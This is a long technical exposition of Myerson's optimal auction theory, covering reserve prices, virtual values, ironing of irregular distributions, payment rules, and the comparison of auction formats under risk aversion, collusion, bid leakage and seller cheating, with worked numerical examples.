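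The seller accepts that waste in order to collect higher payments. Myerson shows why with a single bidder. If the seller always sold, the bidder would claim a tiny value and revenue would be zero. By refusing every offer below 50, the seller earns 25 on average. The bidder has to believe the refusal, and Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, explicitly assume that the seller can promise not to hold another auction if the first one fails.

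### Why the number of bidders does not matter for the reserve

When all bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, the optimal reserve r solves V(r) = t₀, so it does not depend on the number of bidders n. Hartline explains that if a rival's value is above the reserve, the rival's bid sets the price and the reserve is irrelevant. If every rival's value is below the reserve, the seller faces the same trade-off as with one buyer.

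The derivative of the seller's expected payoff with respect to r makes this exact. It equals

n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ f(r) (t₀ − V(r))

The factor F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 bidders all have values below r. Adding bidders changes the size of the derivative but not the point at which it crosses zero. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses this to show that the condition for the best reserve does not depend on how the number of bidders is distributed, so a seller can apply it without knowing how many will turn up.

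The number of bidders does change how much the reserve adds to expected revenue. In the running example, it adds 25 with one bidder, 8.3 with two, and less than 0.01 with ten. With ten bidders, the chance that all the values are below 50 is 1 in 1,024.

### Bidders who differ

Let bidder A's value be uniform between 0 and 100, as before, and bidder B's uniform between 0 and 200. A value t drawn from a uniform distribution with upper limit b has a virtual value of 2t − b. A's virtual value is therefore 2t − 100, with a reserve of 50, and B's is 2t − 200, with a reserve of 100.

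Suppose A's value is 80 and B's is 120. Their virtual values are 60 and 40, so A wins even though B values the object more. To beat A, B would need a virtual value, 2t − 200, above 60, which means a value above 130. In general, B wins only if B's value is at least 100 and exceeds A's by more than 50.

The seller handicaps B because of the rents. Selling to B when B's value is 120 creates a value of 120 but costs the seller 80 in rents to B's higher types, who could claim a value of 120. Selling to A when A's value is 80 creates less value but costs only 20 in rents, because few of A's types have higher values. With the handicap, B gains less by pretending to have a low value.

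The seller's gain also shows up in prices. Suppose that winners pay the lowest value with which they would still have won, and consider the cases in which A's value is 80 and B's is above 100. If the higher value wins, subject to the reserves, B always buys at 100. With the handicap, B must pay 130 to win and does so 70% of the time, which brings in 91 on average. Otherwise A buys, at an average price of 65, which adds 19.5. The average revenue is therefore 110.5 instead of 100, because the seller can charge B more when A is there to buy if B refuses.

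| Rule for A and B | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 41.7 |
| Second-price auction, best common reserve (75) | 55.7 |
| Reserves of 50 for A and 100 for B, higher value wins among those who qualify | 62.5 |
| Highest positive virtual value wins | 64.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting the two reserves separately, and the handicap adds only the last 2.1. The object is worth 108.3 on average to whichever bidder values it more. Under the optimal auction, the seller gets 64.6 of this and the bidders get 27.1. Another 13.5 is lost because the object sometimes goes unsold, and 3.1 is lost because A wins one time in eight with the lower value.

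In Bulow and Roberts's example, A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's is uniform between 10 and 30, so B always values the item more. An ordinary ascending auction therefore always sells to B, with expected revenue of 5. Adding the best minimum bid, 15, raises this to 11.25. The optimal auction raises it to 12.1 by sometimes selling to A. For instance, if A's value is 8 and B's is 17, their virtual values are 6 and 4, so A wins.

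Governments that favour some bidders may therefore lose less money than it seems. McAfee and McMillan, in *Government procurement and international trade*, applied Myerson's theorem to preferences in public purchasing and concluded that the cost of these preferences should not be measured against a policy of treating all firms equally. (In purchasing, the low-cost firms earn the rents, so the buyer ranks firms by cost plus F/f instead of value minus (1 − F)/f.) Ayres and Cramton, in *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, studied a US auction of paging licences in which firms owned by women and minorities received bidding credits. They argued that the credits raised the government's revenue by $45 million because subsidised rivals pushed established firms to bid higher. This estimate covers only one auction and depends on a judgement about how the established firms would have bid without the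 credits.

The case for favouring the weaker bidder can be less strong if bidders prepare for the auction. In *Reduced Forms* (2026), bidders invest before the auction, and they invest more the more often they expect to win. The seller then gains by shifting some wins from the weak bidders to the strong one, relative to Myerson's auction, because this curbs excessive investment. Excluding the weak bidders completely would go too far, because they are still worth selling to when their values are high.

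### The virtual value as marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts noticed that economists had been computing virtual values for a long time under another name. Suppose a seller faces one buyer and posts a price p. The buyer accepts with probability q = 1 − F(p), so q plays the part of the quantity sold and expected revenue is pq. In the running example p = 100 − 100q, revenue is 100q − 100q², and marginal revenue, the slope of revenue with respect to q, is

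100 − 200q = 2p − 100

which is the virtual value of a buyer whose value is p.

At a price of 80 the buyer accepts 20% of the time, for an expected revenue of 16. At 79 the buyer accepts 21% of the time and expected revenue is 16.59. The new 1% of buyers bring in 0.79, and the 20% who would have paid 80 now pay 1 less, which costs 0.20. The net gain of 0.59 from one extra percentage point of sales is a marginal revenue of 59, which equals the virtual value at 79.5. Below a price of 50, each further cut loses more from buyers who would have paid the higher price than it gains from new ones. The best posted price is therefore 50, the same as the reserve.

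For a general distribution, the seller must cut the price by 1/f(p) per unit of added quantity to reach slightly more buyers, and the share 1 − F(p) who were already buying also pay the lower price. Marginal revenue is thus p − (1 − F(p))/f(p). A distribution is regular exactly when marginal revenue falls as quantity rises, that is, when the curve of revenue against quantity is concave. Some recent work starts from this curve. *Coarse Price Discrimination* (2026), for example, defines the virtual value as the curve's slope and sets it to zero where the slope is negative, because the seller can always refuse to sell to those buyers.

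With several bidders, the seller resembles a monopolist dividing a limited stock between separate markets. Suppose customers' values are spread evenly up to 100 in one city and up to 200 in another. Profit is highest when the last unit sold in each city brings in the same marginal revenue, so the monopolist should not simply serve whoever would pay most. Marginal revenue at price p is 2p − 100 in the first city and 2p − 200 in the second, so if both cities buy, the second pays 50 more, which is the handicap that B faces against A.

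Like a monopolist's price discrimination, the optimal auction assumes that buyers can't resell. A monopolist who charges two prices needs to stop customers in the cheap market from selling to those in the expensive one. Likewise, if A could win with a value of 80 and resell to B, who would pay 120, B would have less reason to bid high. Bulow and Roberts point out that the monopolist's many customers would resell in a competitive market, whereas A and B would have to bargain with each other.

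### Common errors

The reserve r should be set where the virtual value equals the seller's own value for the object. If that value is 20 in the running example, then 2r − 100 = 20, so r = 60. The seller's expected payoff, including the 20 when there is no sale, is then 47.7. People often forget the seller's value, which leaves the reserve at 50 and reduces the payoff to 46.7, or use it as the reserve, which reduces the payoff to 37.1.

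The solution of V(r) = t₀ can also fall outside the range of possible values. Suppose a single buyer's value is uniform between 150 and 200, and t₀ = 0. Then V(t) = 2t − 200, which is zero at t = 100. The virtual value is positive throughout the range, so the seller should sell to every type, at a price of 150. A price of 100 would earn 50 less, because every type is willing to pay at least 150.

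With finitely many types there is no density, and the formula needs the gap between neighbouring values. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) gives the discrete version:

virtual value = value − (next value up − value) × (probability of a higher value)/(probability of this value)

Suppose a buyer's value is 40 or 100 with equal probability. The low type's virtual value is 40 − (100 − 40) × 0.5/0.5 = −20, so the seller should charge 100 and earn 50 on average instead of charging 40 and earning 40. Leaving out the gap of 60 between the two values would give 40 − 1 = 39, and the seller would wrongly sell to the low type.

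A subtler mistake is to pool the values of unlike bidders into one distribution. This is easy to do because bidders can differ in ways that past bids do not reveal. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) notes that even bidders who start out alike become unlike once the seller receives different information about each of them. If the seller mixes the values of A and B in equal shares, the pooled virtual value is 2t − 133.3 for values t below 100, which suggests a reserve of 66.7 for both. A second-price auction with that reserve earns 55.2, compared with 64.6 for the rule that uses a separate distribution for each bidder. The mixture is also irregular, because its virtual value rises to 66.7 just below t = 100 and drops to zero there, although A's and B's own virtual values never fall as t rises.

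## Ironing virtual values that fall as values rise

Selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value works only if a bidder's virtual value never falls as their value rises. Where it falls, a bidder can win more often by claiming to value the object less. Myerson's ironing procedure replaces the virtual value with a version that never falls as the bidder's value rises, and the seller ranks bidders by that version.

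### How the unironed rule fails

The running example is regular, so it takes another distribution to show the problem. Suppose that each bidder's value is uniform between 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and uniform between 2 and 4 with probability 1/3. This could happen if a third of bidders are collectors and the seller can't tell which. The density is 2/3 below 2 and 1/6 above it, so the virtual value is

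V(t) = 2t − 2.5 for t below 2, and V(t) = 2t − 4 for t above 2

The virtual value drops from 1.5 to 0 at t = 2. Types just above 2 are a quarter as common as types just below, but selling to either raises the rents of nearly the same group of higher types.

Suppose there are two bidders and the seller places no value on the object. Under the unironed rule, a bidder who reports 1.9 has a virtual value of 1.3 and beats any rival with a value below 1.9 or between 2 and 2.65, so the winning probability is 0.708. A bidder who reports 2.1 has a virtual value of 0.2 and wins with probability 0.25. No payments can keep bidders truthful when the winning probability falls as the reported value rises. If the seller uses the envelope formula anyway, a bidder with a value of 2.1 has an expected payoff of 0.380 from reporting truthfully and 0.426 from reporting 1.9.

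A seller who overlooked this would expect to earn 1.591, the average of the higher virtual value when it is positive, but no feasible auction earns that much.

### Myerson's construction

Myerson builds the ironed virtual value in five steps.

1. Express the virtual value by quantile. The quantile of a value t is q = F(t), the probability of a lower value, and h(q) is the virtual value at that quantile. In the example, the value at quantile q is 1 + 1.5q up to q = 2/3 and 6q − 2 after that, so h(q) is 3q − 0.5 and then 12q − 8.
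2. Integrate h from 0 to q to get H(q). Here H(q) = 1.5q² − 0.5q up to q = 2/3, and H(q) = 6q² − 8q + 3 after that.
3. Take the convex hull G, the highest convex function that never exceeds H. It has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve. In the example, H has a kink at q = 2/3 that sticks up, and the string passes below it in a straight line from q = 0.5, where H is 0.125, to q = 0.75, where H is 0.375. Everywhere else G equals H.
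4. Differentiate G. The straight part has a slope of (0.375 − 0.125)/0.25 = 1, which is also the slope of H at both points where the line touches it.
5. Map the quantiles back to values. Quantile 0.5 is a value of 1.75 and quantile 0.75 is a value of 2.5.

The ironed virtual value, written V̄(t), is therefore 2t − 2.5 below 1.75, 1 from 1.75 to 2.5, and 2t − 4 above 2.5. (Myerson assumed a continuous density. The jump in this one does no harm, because H is still continuous.)

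The constant 1 is the average virtual value over the ironed range. Values from 1.75 to 2 have probability 1/6 and an average virtual value of 1.25, while values from 2 to 2.5 have probability 1/12 and an average of 0.5. Weighting these averages by probability gives (1.25/6 + 0.5/12)/(1/4) = 1. Weighting them by interval length instead would give 0.75, which is why the construction uses quantiles.

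The ironed range is much wider than the single point at which the virtual value falls. Pooling only the values from 1.9 to 2.1 would give them an average virtual value of 1.14, but a value just under 1.9 has a virtual value of 1.3, so the virtual value would still fall. As *Ironing in the Dark* (2015) points out, where to iron depends on the whole distribution. This makes irregular distributions harder to learn from data than regular ones, for which a seller facing bidders with identically distributed values needs to learn only the reserve price.

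*Targeting Makes Sample Efficiency in Auction Design* (2021) describes ironing as rounding values down, which gives another way to check the result. Suppose the seller treats every value between 1.75 and 2.5 as 1.75. That value then has probability 1/4, the next value up is 2.5, and the probability of a higher value is also 1/4. The discrete formula for the virtual value gives 1.75 − 0.75 × (1/4)/(1/4) = 1.

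The optimal auction sells to the bidder with the higher ironed virtual value if it is positive, so the reserve is 1.25. A bidder with value 2.6 beats one with value 2.4, but if the two values are 1.8 and 2.4, their ironed virtual values are equal and the seller picks the winner at random. Every type in the ironed range wins with probability 0.5 + 0.25/2 = 0.625.

This auction earns 1.567 on average, less than half a percent more than the 1.560 earned by a second-price auction with its best reserve, also 1.25. *Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (2020) works through a different irregular distribution, on values from 1 to 2, and also finds that the second-price auction with its best reserve earns strictly less than the ironed optimum.

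### The same step on the revenue curve

Ironing has a simple meaning in terms of the revenue from one buyer. Let R(x) be the revenue from a posted price that the buyer accepts with probability x. The virtual value is the slope of R, so adding up virtual values from the lowest type gives

H(q) = R(1) − R(1 − q)

H is thus the revenue curve R turned upside down and read from right to left, and its convex hull corresponds to the concave hull of R. *Revenue Monotonicity Under Misspecified Bidders* (2020) describes ironing in this form. Ironing replaces each stretch of R below the concave hull with a straight line, whose constant slope is the ironed virtual value there.

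In the example, a price of 1.75 sells half the time and earns 0.875, and a price of 2.5 sells a quarter of the time and earns 0.625. A price of 2 sells a third of the time and earns 0.667, but the straight line between the other two points on the revenue curve gives 0.708 at the same probability of sale. A seller can earn 0.708 by using both prices.

Suppose the seller has tickets for a third of a large crowd whose values follow this distribution. At a price of 2 the tickets sell out, earning 0.667 per member of the crowd. The seller could instead charge 2.25 for a guaranteed ticket and sell the remaining tickets by lottery at 1.75 each. The quarter of the crowd with values above 2.5 buy guaranteed tickets. Another quarter, with values between 1.75 and 2.5, enter the lottery, and each has a one in three chance of getting a ticket. A person who values a ticket at exactly 2.5 expects to gain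 0.25 either way. Revenue per member of the crowd rises to 0.25 × 2.25 + 1.75/12 = 0.708. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* draws this connection between auctions with symmetric bidders and the sale of a fixed stock to a continuum of buyers, which Loertscher and Muir studied in 2022.

With one buyer and one object, the seller doesn't need a lottery, but ironing still matters for the price. If the object is worth 1.2 to the seller, the usual equation V(r) = 1.2 has two solutions, 1.85 and 2.6. The lower price gains the seller 0.282 on average over keeping the object, and the higher price gains 0.327. The ironed virtual value reaches 1.2 only at 2.6, the better price. As the seller's own value rises past 1, the best price jumps from 1.75 to 2.5, and no price in between is ever best. Myerson interprets the ironed virtual value V̄(t) as the highest value the seller could put on the object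 and still be willing to sell to a lone bidder at a price of t or less.

With finitely many types, the revenue curve is a set of points, and Yoon uses the lowest concave curve that passes on or above them. Suppose a buyer's value is 40, 50 or 100 with equal probability. Prices of 100, 50 and 40 sell with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so expected revenue is 33.3, 33.3 and 40. Starting from the origin, the slopes between successive points give virtual values of 100 for the top type, 0 for the middle type and 20 for the lowest. The line from the point for a price of 100 to the point for a price of 40 has a slope of 10, so the two lower types get an ironed virtual value of 10.

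### Why no feasible auction earns more

The proof compares the real virtual values with the ironed ones. For any bidder and any rule, integration by parts gives

∫ V(t)Q(t)f(t) dt = ∫ V̄(t)Q(t)f(t) dt − ∫ [H(F(t)) − G(F(t))] dQ(t)

where dQ(t) is the rise in the winning probability at t. There are no boundary terms because the hull meets the curve at both ends.

In a feasible auction Q never falls, and H is never below G, so the last integral is at least zero. Revenue therefore cannot exceed the expected ironed virtual value of the winner. The seller maximizes this bound by selling to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, or keeping the object if no bidder's ironed virtual value exceeds t₀.

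That rule also reaches the bound. Wherever G is below H, G is a straight line, so V̄ is constant and every type there has the same chance of winning. Q therefore does not rise on that stretch, so the last integral is zero. The rule is feasible because V̄ never falls, so a higher report never reduces a bidder's chance of winning.

To earn the optimal revenue, the seller must break ties in ironed virtual value without regard to where the reports fall within the ironed range. Myerson's rule gives tied bidders equal chances, but a fixed order in which one bidder always wins ties would earn the same. In the example, the second-price auction with a reserve of 1.25 also always sells to a bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, but it breaks ties in favour of the higher value. Q therefore rises across the ironed range, and the last integral is 0.0035 for each bidder. The total, 0.007, is the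 revenue this auction loses relative to the optimum.

### Other objectives and other routes

Myerson's averaging works because a bidder's virtual value does not depend on how much the seller gives that bidder. It may depend on this when the seller chooses a quality for each buyer and demanding buyers cost more to serve. The effect of slightly more quality on profit can then fall with the buyer's type at some quality levels and rise at others, so one ironed number per type is not enough. *Ironing without control* (Toikka 2011) instead irons separately at each quality level, by integrating marginal profit over types, taking the convex hull and differentiating. Adding the results over quality levels gives a generalised objective that the seller can maximise separately for each type. If several qualities are best for some types, always choosing the highest, or always the lowest, gives an optimal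 rule in which quality never falls as type rises.

The method requires that the seller not have increasing returns to quality. The older approach, optimal control, had to assume that the allocation changes without jumps. This rules out auctions, where a buyer's probability of winning can jump from zero at the reserve price. Toikka also proved that, with a single buyer, pooling wherever G is below H is necessary for an optimum, whereas Myerson had shown only that it is sufficient.

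Tokarski, in *Ironing Without Concavification*, first solves the problem without the monotonicity constraint, then repairs the solution. With one buyer and an object worth 1.2 to the seller, the unconstrained rule sells to values between 1.85 and 2 and to values above 2.6. Removing the gap between 2 and 2.6 leaves two main candidates, selling to everyone above 1.85 or only to those above 2.6, and the seller picks the more profitable one. This method works even when the seller can offer only a few quality levels, or when returns increase at first, as long as profit from each type has a single peak.

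Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) showed in *Extreme Points and Majorization* that, for symmetric bidders, one can describe the possible solutions before calculating any virtual values. One rising function weakly majorises another if the area under it to the right of every threshold is at least as large. With n bidders and a single object, Border's condition requires the winning probability, as a function of the quantile q, to be weakly majorised by qⁿ⁻¹, the winning probability when the highest value always wins.

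Expected revenue is linear in the winning probabilities, so some extreme point of this set is optimal. An extreme point is a rule that is not a mixture of two other feasible rules. Kleiner and colleagues proved that every extreme point excludes all types below some cutoff. Above the cutoff, it either ranks types by value or pools them in intervals, giving every type in an interval the average winning probability that ranking would have given that interval. In the example, the optimal auction excludes quantiles below 1/6, pools those from 0.5 to 0.75 at a winning probability of 0.625, and otherwise has Q = q. The virtual values determine the cutoff and the pooled intervals. The cutoff is where the ironed virtual value turns positive, and the pooled intervals are those where the hull is straight.

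In a later overview with the same title, Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026) derive ironing from linear programming duality. The dual problem is to find a concave function above a given curve with the smallest possible average. The concave hull is the lowest such function at every point, so it solves the problem whatever weights the average uses. Some information disclosure problems reverse the majorisation constraint, and the dual problem is then to find a convex function above the curve. In general, no convex function above the curve is lowest at every point, so ironing has no known equivalent here, and one has to guess a solution and verify it.

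Distributions that put positive probability on a single value need a different method, because the density in Myerson's formula does not exist there. This case arises in *Randomly Wrong Signals* when a seller updates beliefs after a prediction of a bidder's value. The paper uses Monteiro and Svaiter's 2010 technique, which builds a generalised hull over values instead of quantiles. The technique describes the optimal auction, but computing it can require solving infinitely many optimisation problems.

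### Ironing when buyers cannot make every bid

Ironing is necessary because the winning probability Q cannot fall as a bidder's value rises, a constraint that holds because bidders can lie in both directions. Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, study auctions in which some lies are impossible. Buyers may be unable to overbid, for instance, or to make any bid that risks a loss. In some truthful auctions, the winning probability can then fall as values rise, so the bound in Myerson's proof no longer covers every truthful auction.

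They proved that the auction that maximises ironed virtual values still earns the most revenue, for any number of buyers and for irregular distributions. This includes the case Yoon had left open, in which types form a continuum and buyers cannot overbid. The example makes the result easier to believe, because the profitable lie there was to claim 1.9 instead of 2.1, and a ban on overbidding would not prevent an underbid.

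Their proof relabels bids. For example, two buyers with values uniform between 1 and 2 compete for two units, and the first buyer expects 1.2 units from a bid below 1.9 but 1 unit from a higher bid. The new auction treats the first buyer's bids below 1.1 as the old one treated bids above 1.9, and treats higher bids as the old one treated bids below 1.9. Each set of outcomes occurs as often as before, so nothing changes for the other buyer, and the first buyer's expected allocation now rises with the bid. Berzack and colleagues show that, with suitable new payments, such a change never lowers revenue. Repeating it for each buyer produces an auction in which no buyer's probability of winning falls as their bid rises, so Myerson's ironing argument applies.

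The theorem assumes that buyers with higher values can do anything that buyers with lower values can, and that no buyer faces a hard cap on payments, so it does not cover fixed budgets. It also assumes that the seller wants revenue. A seller who instead wants to leave buyers as well off as possible can exploit their constraints. With three buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best auction for unconstrained buyers gives the object away at random, for a total buyer surplus of 0.5. If buyers refuse any risk of a loss, the seller can give the object to the highest bidder and occasionally charge the full bid, which deters overbidding and raises the surplus to 0.7.

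## Setting the payments and choosing an auction format

Ranking bidders by virtual value, ironed where necessary, determines who should win. The envelope formula then determines what each type must pay on average, but many payment rules give the same averages. Myerson chose one that applies the formula separately to each list of rivals' reports. Under this rule, truthful reporting is best for a bidder whatever the rivals report, whereas Bayesian incentive compatibility only requires it to be best on average when rivals report truthfully.

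### The lowest winning report

Hold the rivals' reports fixed, and let p(s) be a bidder's chance of winning against them with a report of s. A bidder who reports t pays

x = t p(t) − ∫ₐᵗ p(s) ds

Averaging over the rivals' types turns p into Q and x into the payment X(t) found earlier, with U(a) = 0. If the rule uses no lotteries, p jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold z, the lowest report that wins. A winner then pays t − (t − z) = z, and a loser pays nothing because both terms are zero.

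In the running example, the threshold is the rival's report or 50, whichever is higher. A bidder with value 80 pays 70 if the rival reports 70, and pays 50 if the rival reports 30.

With bidders A (values up to 100) and B (values up to 200), the thresholds include B's handicap of 50. If the values are 80 and 120, A wins and pays 70, because a report of 70 would give A a virtual value of 40, the same as B's. Charging A 40, B's virtual value, would be too little, and charging A 120, B's report, would exceed A's value. If B's value were 150, B would win and pay 130.

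When tied bidders toss a coin, the formula still works, but the price may not equal any bidder's report. In the ironing example, values from 1.75 to 2.5 tie. If the rival's value is in that range, a bidder whose value is also in the range wins half the time and pays 1.75 after winning, while a bidder with a value above 2.5 always wins and pays 2.125. At that price, a bidder with a value of exactly 2.5 gains 0.375, the same as from a half chance of buying at 1.75.

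### Truth as a dominant strategy

A bidder's own report does not affect the threshold, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in Vickrey's second-price auction. A winner never pays more than the object is worth to them and a loser pays nothing, so the auction satisfies the ex post participation constraint.

Another advantage, which Myerson pointed out, is that bidders still do best to take part and tell the truth even if the seller misjudges the distributions, because the payment formula contains no densities. The seller may still set the wrong reserves and lose revenue.

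### What the stronger conditions cost

The derivation required only BIC and interim participation, but the optimal auction also satisfies the stronger versions of both. Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved more generally that for any BIC auction with independent private values, optimal or not, some dominant-strategy auction gives every type the same expected chance of winning and the same expected payment.

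In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) extended the result beyond auctions to other collective choices, such as public goods, and to finitely many types. The equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism preserves each type's expected payoff and the total expected surplus, and hence the seller's expected revenue. If the original mechanism satisfies interim participation, the dominant-strategy mechanism satisfies ex post participation.

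Among the rules with the required interim winning probabilities, their proof picks the one with the smallest average sum of squared winning probabilities. Suppose that under this rule a higher report lowered a bidder's chance of winning for some rival reports. Since the bidder's interim probability never falls as the report rises, the higher report must raise the chance for other rival reports. Shifting a little probability to shrink both differences would leave the interim probabilities unchanged and reduce the average sum of squares, so the original rule could not have had the smallest one.

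However, the new mechanism may give the object to different people. Suppose a regulator is allocating an innovation to one of two firms, with values uniform between 0 and 100, and wants to keep a much stronger firm from driving out its rival. The firm with the higher value wins unless the values differ by more than 50, in which case neither firm gets the innovation. A firm with value t then wins with probability Q(t), which is t/100 up to 50 and one half above that. Q never decreases, so there are payments that make the rule BIC. But against a rival with value 20, a firm would win if it reported 60 and lose if it reported 80, so no payments can make honesty a dominant strategy.

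The equivalent dominant-strategy rule gives each firm the innovation with probability Q(t), regardless of the other's report, and leaves expected payoffs and revenue unchanged. But with values of 90 and 10, the stronger firm now gets the innovation half the time, which the regulator wanted to prevent. The theorem is therefore enough for a seller who cares about revenue, but not for a designer who cares about the outcome for each pair of values.

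Equivalence can fail when values are correlated, when one bidder's information affects another's value, when payoffs are not linear in the type, or when a type consists of several numbers. Gershkov and colleagues give an example of the last case, in which a seller must sell two identical units to two bidders. Each bidder's values for the first and second units are (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), with equal probability. The best BIC auction earns 191/45, or about 4.24, and the best dominant-strategy auction earns 38/9, or about 4.22. The gap is only about half a percent, but it shows that the theorem does not hold in general for several units.

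### Three formats with the same revenue

By revenue equivalence, a seller in the running example can earn the optimal 41.7 from any format that sells to the bidder with the higher value whenever that value exceeds 50 and gives the lowest type an expected payoff of zero. The second-price auction with a reserve of 50 is one such format.

A first-price auction with a reserve of 50 is another. As before, the bid is the average payment divided by the chance of winning:

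bid = [(t² + 2500)/200] / (t/100) = (t² + 2500)/(2t)

This gives the earlier 55.6 for a value of 80, and 62.5 for a value of 100. The calculation assumed that the higher value wins, and these bids satisfy that assumption because they rise with value above 50. Any bid from 50 to 62.5 imitates some type, and under BIC imitation cannot raise the bidder's expected gain. For instance, a bidder with value 80 who bids 60 wins 93% of the time instead of 80%, but expects to gain 18.6 instead of 19.5. Bids above 62.5 cost more without winning more often.

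In an all-pay auction, the bid is the average payment itself, (t² + 2500)/200.

| Value | Second-price bid | First-price bid | All-pay bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 55.6 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The minimum bid in the all-pay auction must be 25, because a bidder with value 50 wins only half the time. If the seller kept the minimum of 50 from the other formats, everyone with a value below 70.7 would stay out and revenue would fall to 36.2. The all-pay auction also violates ex post participation. A bidder with value 80 loses one time in five, still owes 44.5, and may refuse to pay.

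### Ease of bidding, risk and collusion

The second-price auction is in principle the easiest for bidders, since they need no beliefs about their rivals. In a first-price auction, they must know the distribution of rivals' values and work out how far below their own values to bid. In practice, though, people make mistakes in sealed second-price auctions. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, cite an experiment in which bidders did substantially better once they learned that their sealed bids would serve as dropout prices in a simulated ascending auction.

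Feffer and Tokarski study when bidders can apply what they know about one auction to another. Bidders can do this when only the reserve changes. If the reserve in a first-price auction rises by 10, a bidder can subtract 10 from everyone's value, work out the bid as under the old reserve and add the 10 back. No such relabelling turns a first-price auction into a second-price auction. Feffer and Tokarski also suggest that unfamiliarity helps explain why sellers avoid randomised auctions, which are sometimes optimal when value distributions are irregular.

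When bidders are risk-averse, the seller does better with a first-price auction than with a second-price one. Risk-averse bidders bid more in a first-price auction because they accept a smaller profit from winning in return for losing less often. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value remains a dominant strategy, so risk aversion does not change the bids. Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, cites 1987 results by McAfee and McMillan and by Matthews on bidders who mind a given risk less as they get richer. With such bidders, a first-price auction that conceals the number of bidders can earn more than a second-price auction or a first-price auction that discloses the number.

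Collusion is also harder to sustain in a first-price auction. Suppose two bidders with values of 90 and 80 agree that the first will buy at the reserve of 50. In a second-price auction, the first bidder can bid 100, and the second would then have to pay 100 to win. In a first-price auction, the first bidder has to bid close to 50 to benefit from the agreement, so the second can bid 51 and gain 29.

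### Leaked bids

A first-price auction depends on bids staying secret. If the second bidder in the running example always sees the first bidder's bid, they will narrowly outbid any bid below their own value. A first bidder who knows this, has value t and bids b therefore wins with probability b/100 and expects to gain (t − b)b/100. This gain never rises with b at or above the reserve of 50, so a first bidder who bids at all bids 50. The second bidder then bids slightly more if their value is above 50, and otherwise stays out. The auction works like a posted price of 50 and earns 37.5 on average instead of 41.7. It also sells to the second bidder when their value is 60 and the first bidder's is 80.

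In *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026) call an equilibrium leakage-proof if no bidder would act on leaked information. They proved that if a mechanism can deliver given expected payoffs under every possible pattern of leaks, then it has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs once moves that never occur in equilibrium are removed. Any dominant-strategy auction has a leakage-proof equilibrium, because each bidder's best bid is the same whatever the rivals do, so learning their bids would not change it.

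Some auctions that are only BIC qualify too. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. Without leaks, this is equivalent to a first-price auction, because choosing when to accept is the same as choosing a bid. But in a Dutch auction the seller can offer each price to one bidder at a time, so there are no simultaneous moves to leak. Häfner and colleagues show that, for a single object, a suitable Dutch auction earns Myerson's optimal revenue even when the distributions are irregular, which a second-price auction with a reserve generally cannot do.

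In the two-unit example of Gershkov and colleagues, an auction can protect against leaks without meeting the stronger, dominant-strategy incentive condition. In the procedure of Häfner and colleagues, the seller publicly asks each bidder in turn whether they have the highest type, then asks those who said no whether they have the middle one. With suitable payments, this procedure earns the full 191/45, more than any dominant-strategy auction can.

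### A seller who invents bids

The seller can also cheat, even within a single sale. If the highest bid in a second-price auction is 100 and the next is 60, the seller can claim that the second bid was 99, and the winner cannot tell. Akbarpour and Li (2020) report in *Credible Auctions* that online advertising auctioneers have raised price floors after seeing the bids, and that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fictitious bids.

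They model a seller who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules whenever every bidder's experience still has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the seller cannot gain from such undetectable cheating. Their main result covers optimal auctions in which only the winner pays, with bidders whose values come from the same regular distribution. Such an auction can have any two of these three properties, but not all three:

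- it is static, meaning that each bidder acts once without seeing anything of the others' play;
- honest bidding is a dominant strategy;
- it is credible.

With the optimal reserve, the first-price auction is the only static and credible auction. Its winner pays their own bid, which the seller cannot misreport to them. The second-price auction is the only static auction with dominant strategies. Under some technical conditions, the ascending auction is the only credible auction with dominant strategies.

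The ascending auction is credible because a seller who invents bids may lose the sale. Suppose the rival in the running example drops out at 60. The remaining bidder's value is then equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. The seller can accept 60 or pretend the rival is still bidding until the price reaches 70. The remaining bidder will pay 70 with probability 0.75, so pretending earns 52.5 on average, less than the 60 the seller could have had. Virtual values are positive above the optimal reserve, so raising the price further never increases the seller's expected revenue. With no reserve, the seller would be tempted to push the price up to 50 with invented bids.

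The same approach works for A and B. The seller runs two price clocks, starting A's at 50 and B's at 100, and raises both at the same rate. If B drops out at 120, A's clock shows 70, which is A's threshold payment.

This result also limits the revelation principle, which assumes that the seller will follow the announced rules. In a direct mechanism the seller learns every type before setting the price. An ascending auction never reveals how much more the winner would have paid, so a seller who cannot promise to follow the rules may do better with a mechanism that collects less information.

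### Sealing bids with cryptography

Akbarpour and Li's ascending auction may need many rounds, so Ferreira and Weinberg proposed a two-round auction in 2020. Each bidder first sends a deposit and a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it later. Bidders reveal their bids only after the seller has sent them the full list of commitments. Anyone who fails to reveal their bid loses the deposit.

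The seller can still plant fake bids, but must choose them before seeing the real ones. Suppose the seller plants 70, 80 and 90, and the only real bidder reveals 85. The seller can reveal the 70 and 80 and withhold the 90, which raises the price from 50 to 80 but forfeits one deposit. If the real bid were 60, the seller would have to withhold all three and forfeit three deposits. A large enough deposit makes planting bids unprofitable on average.

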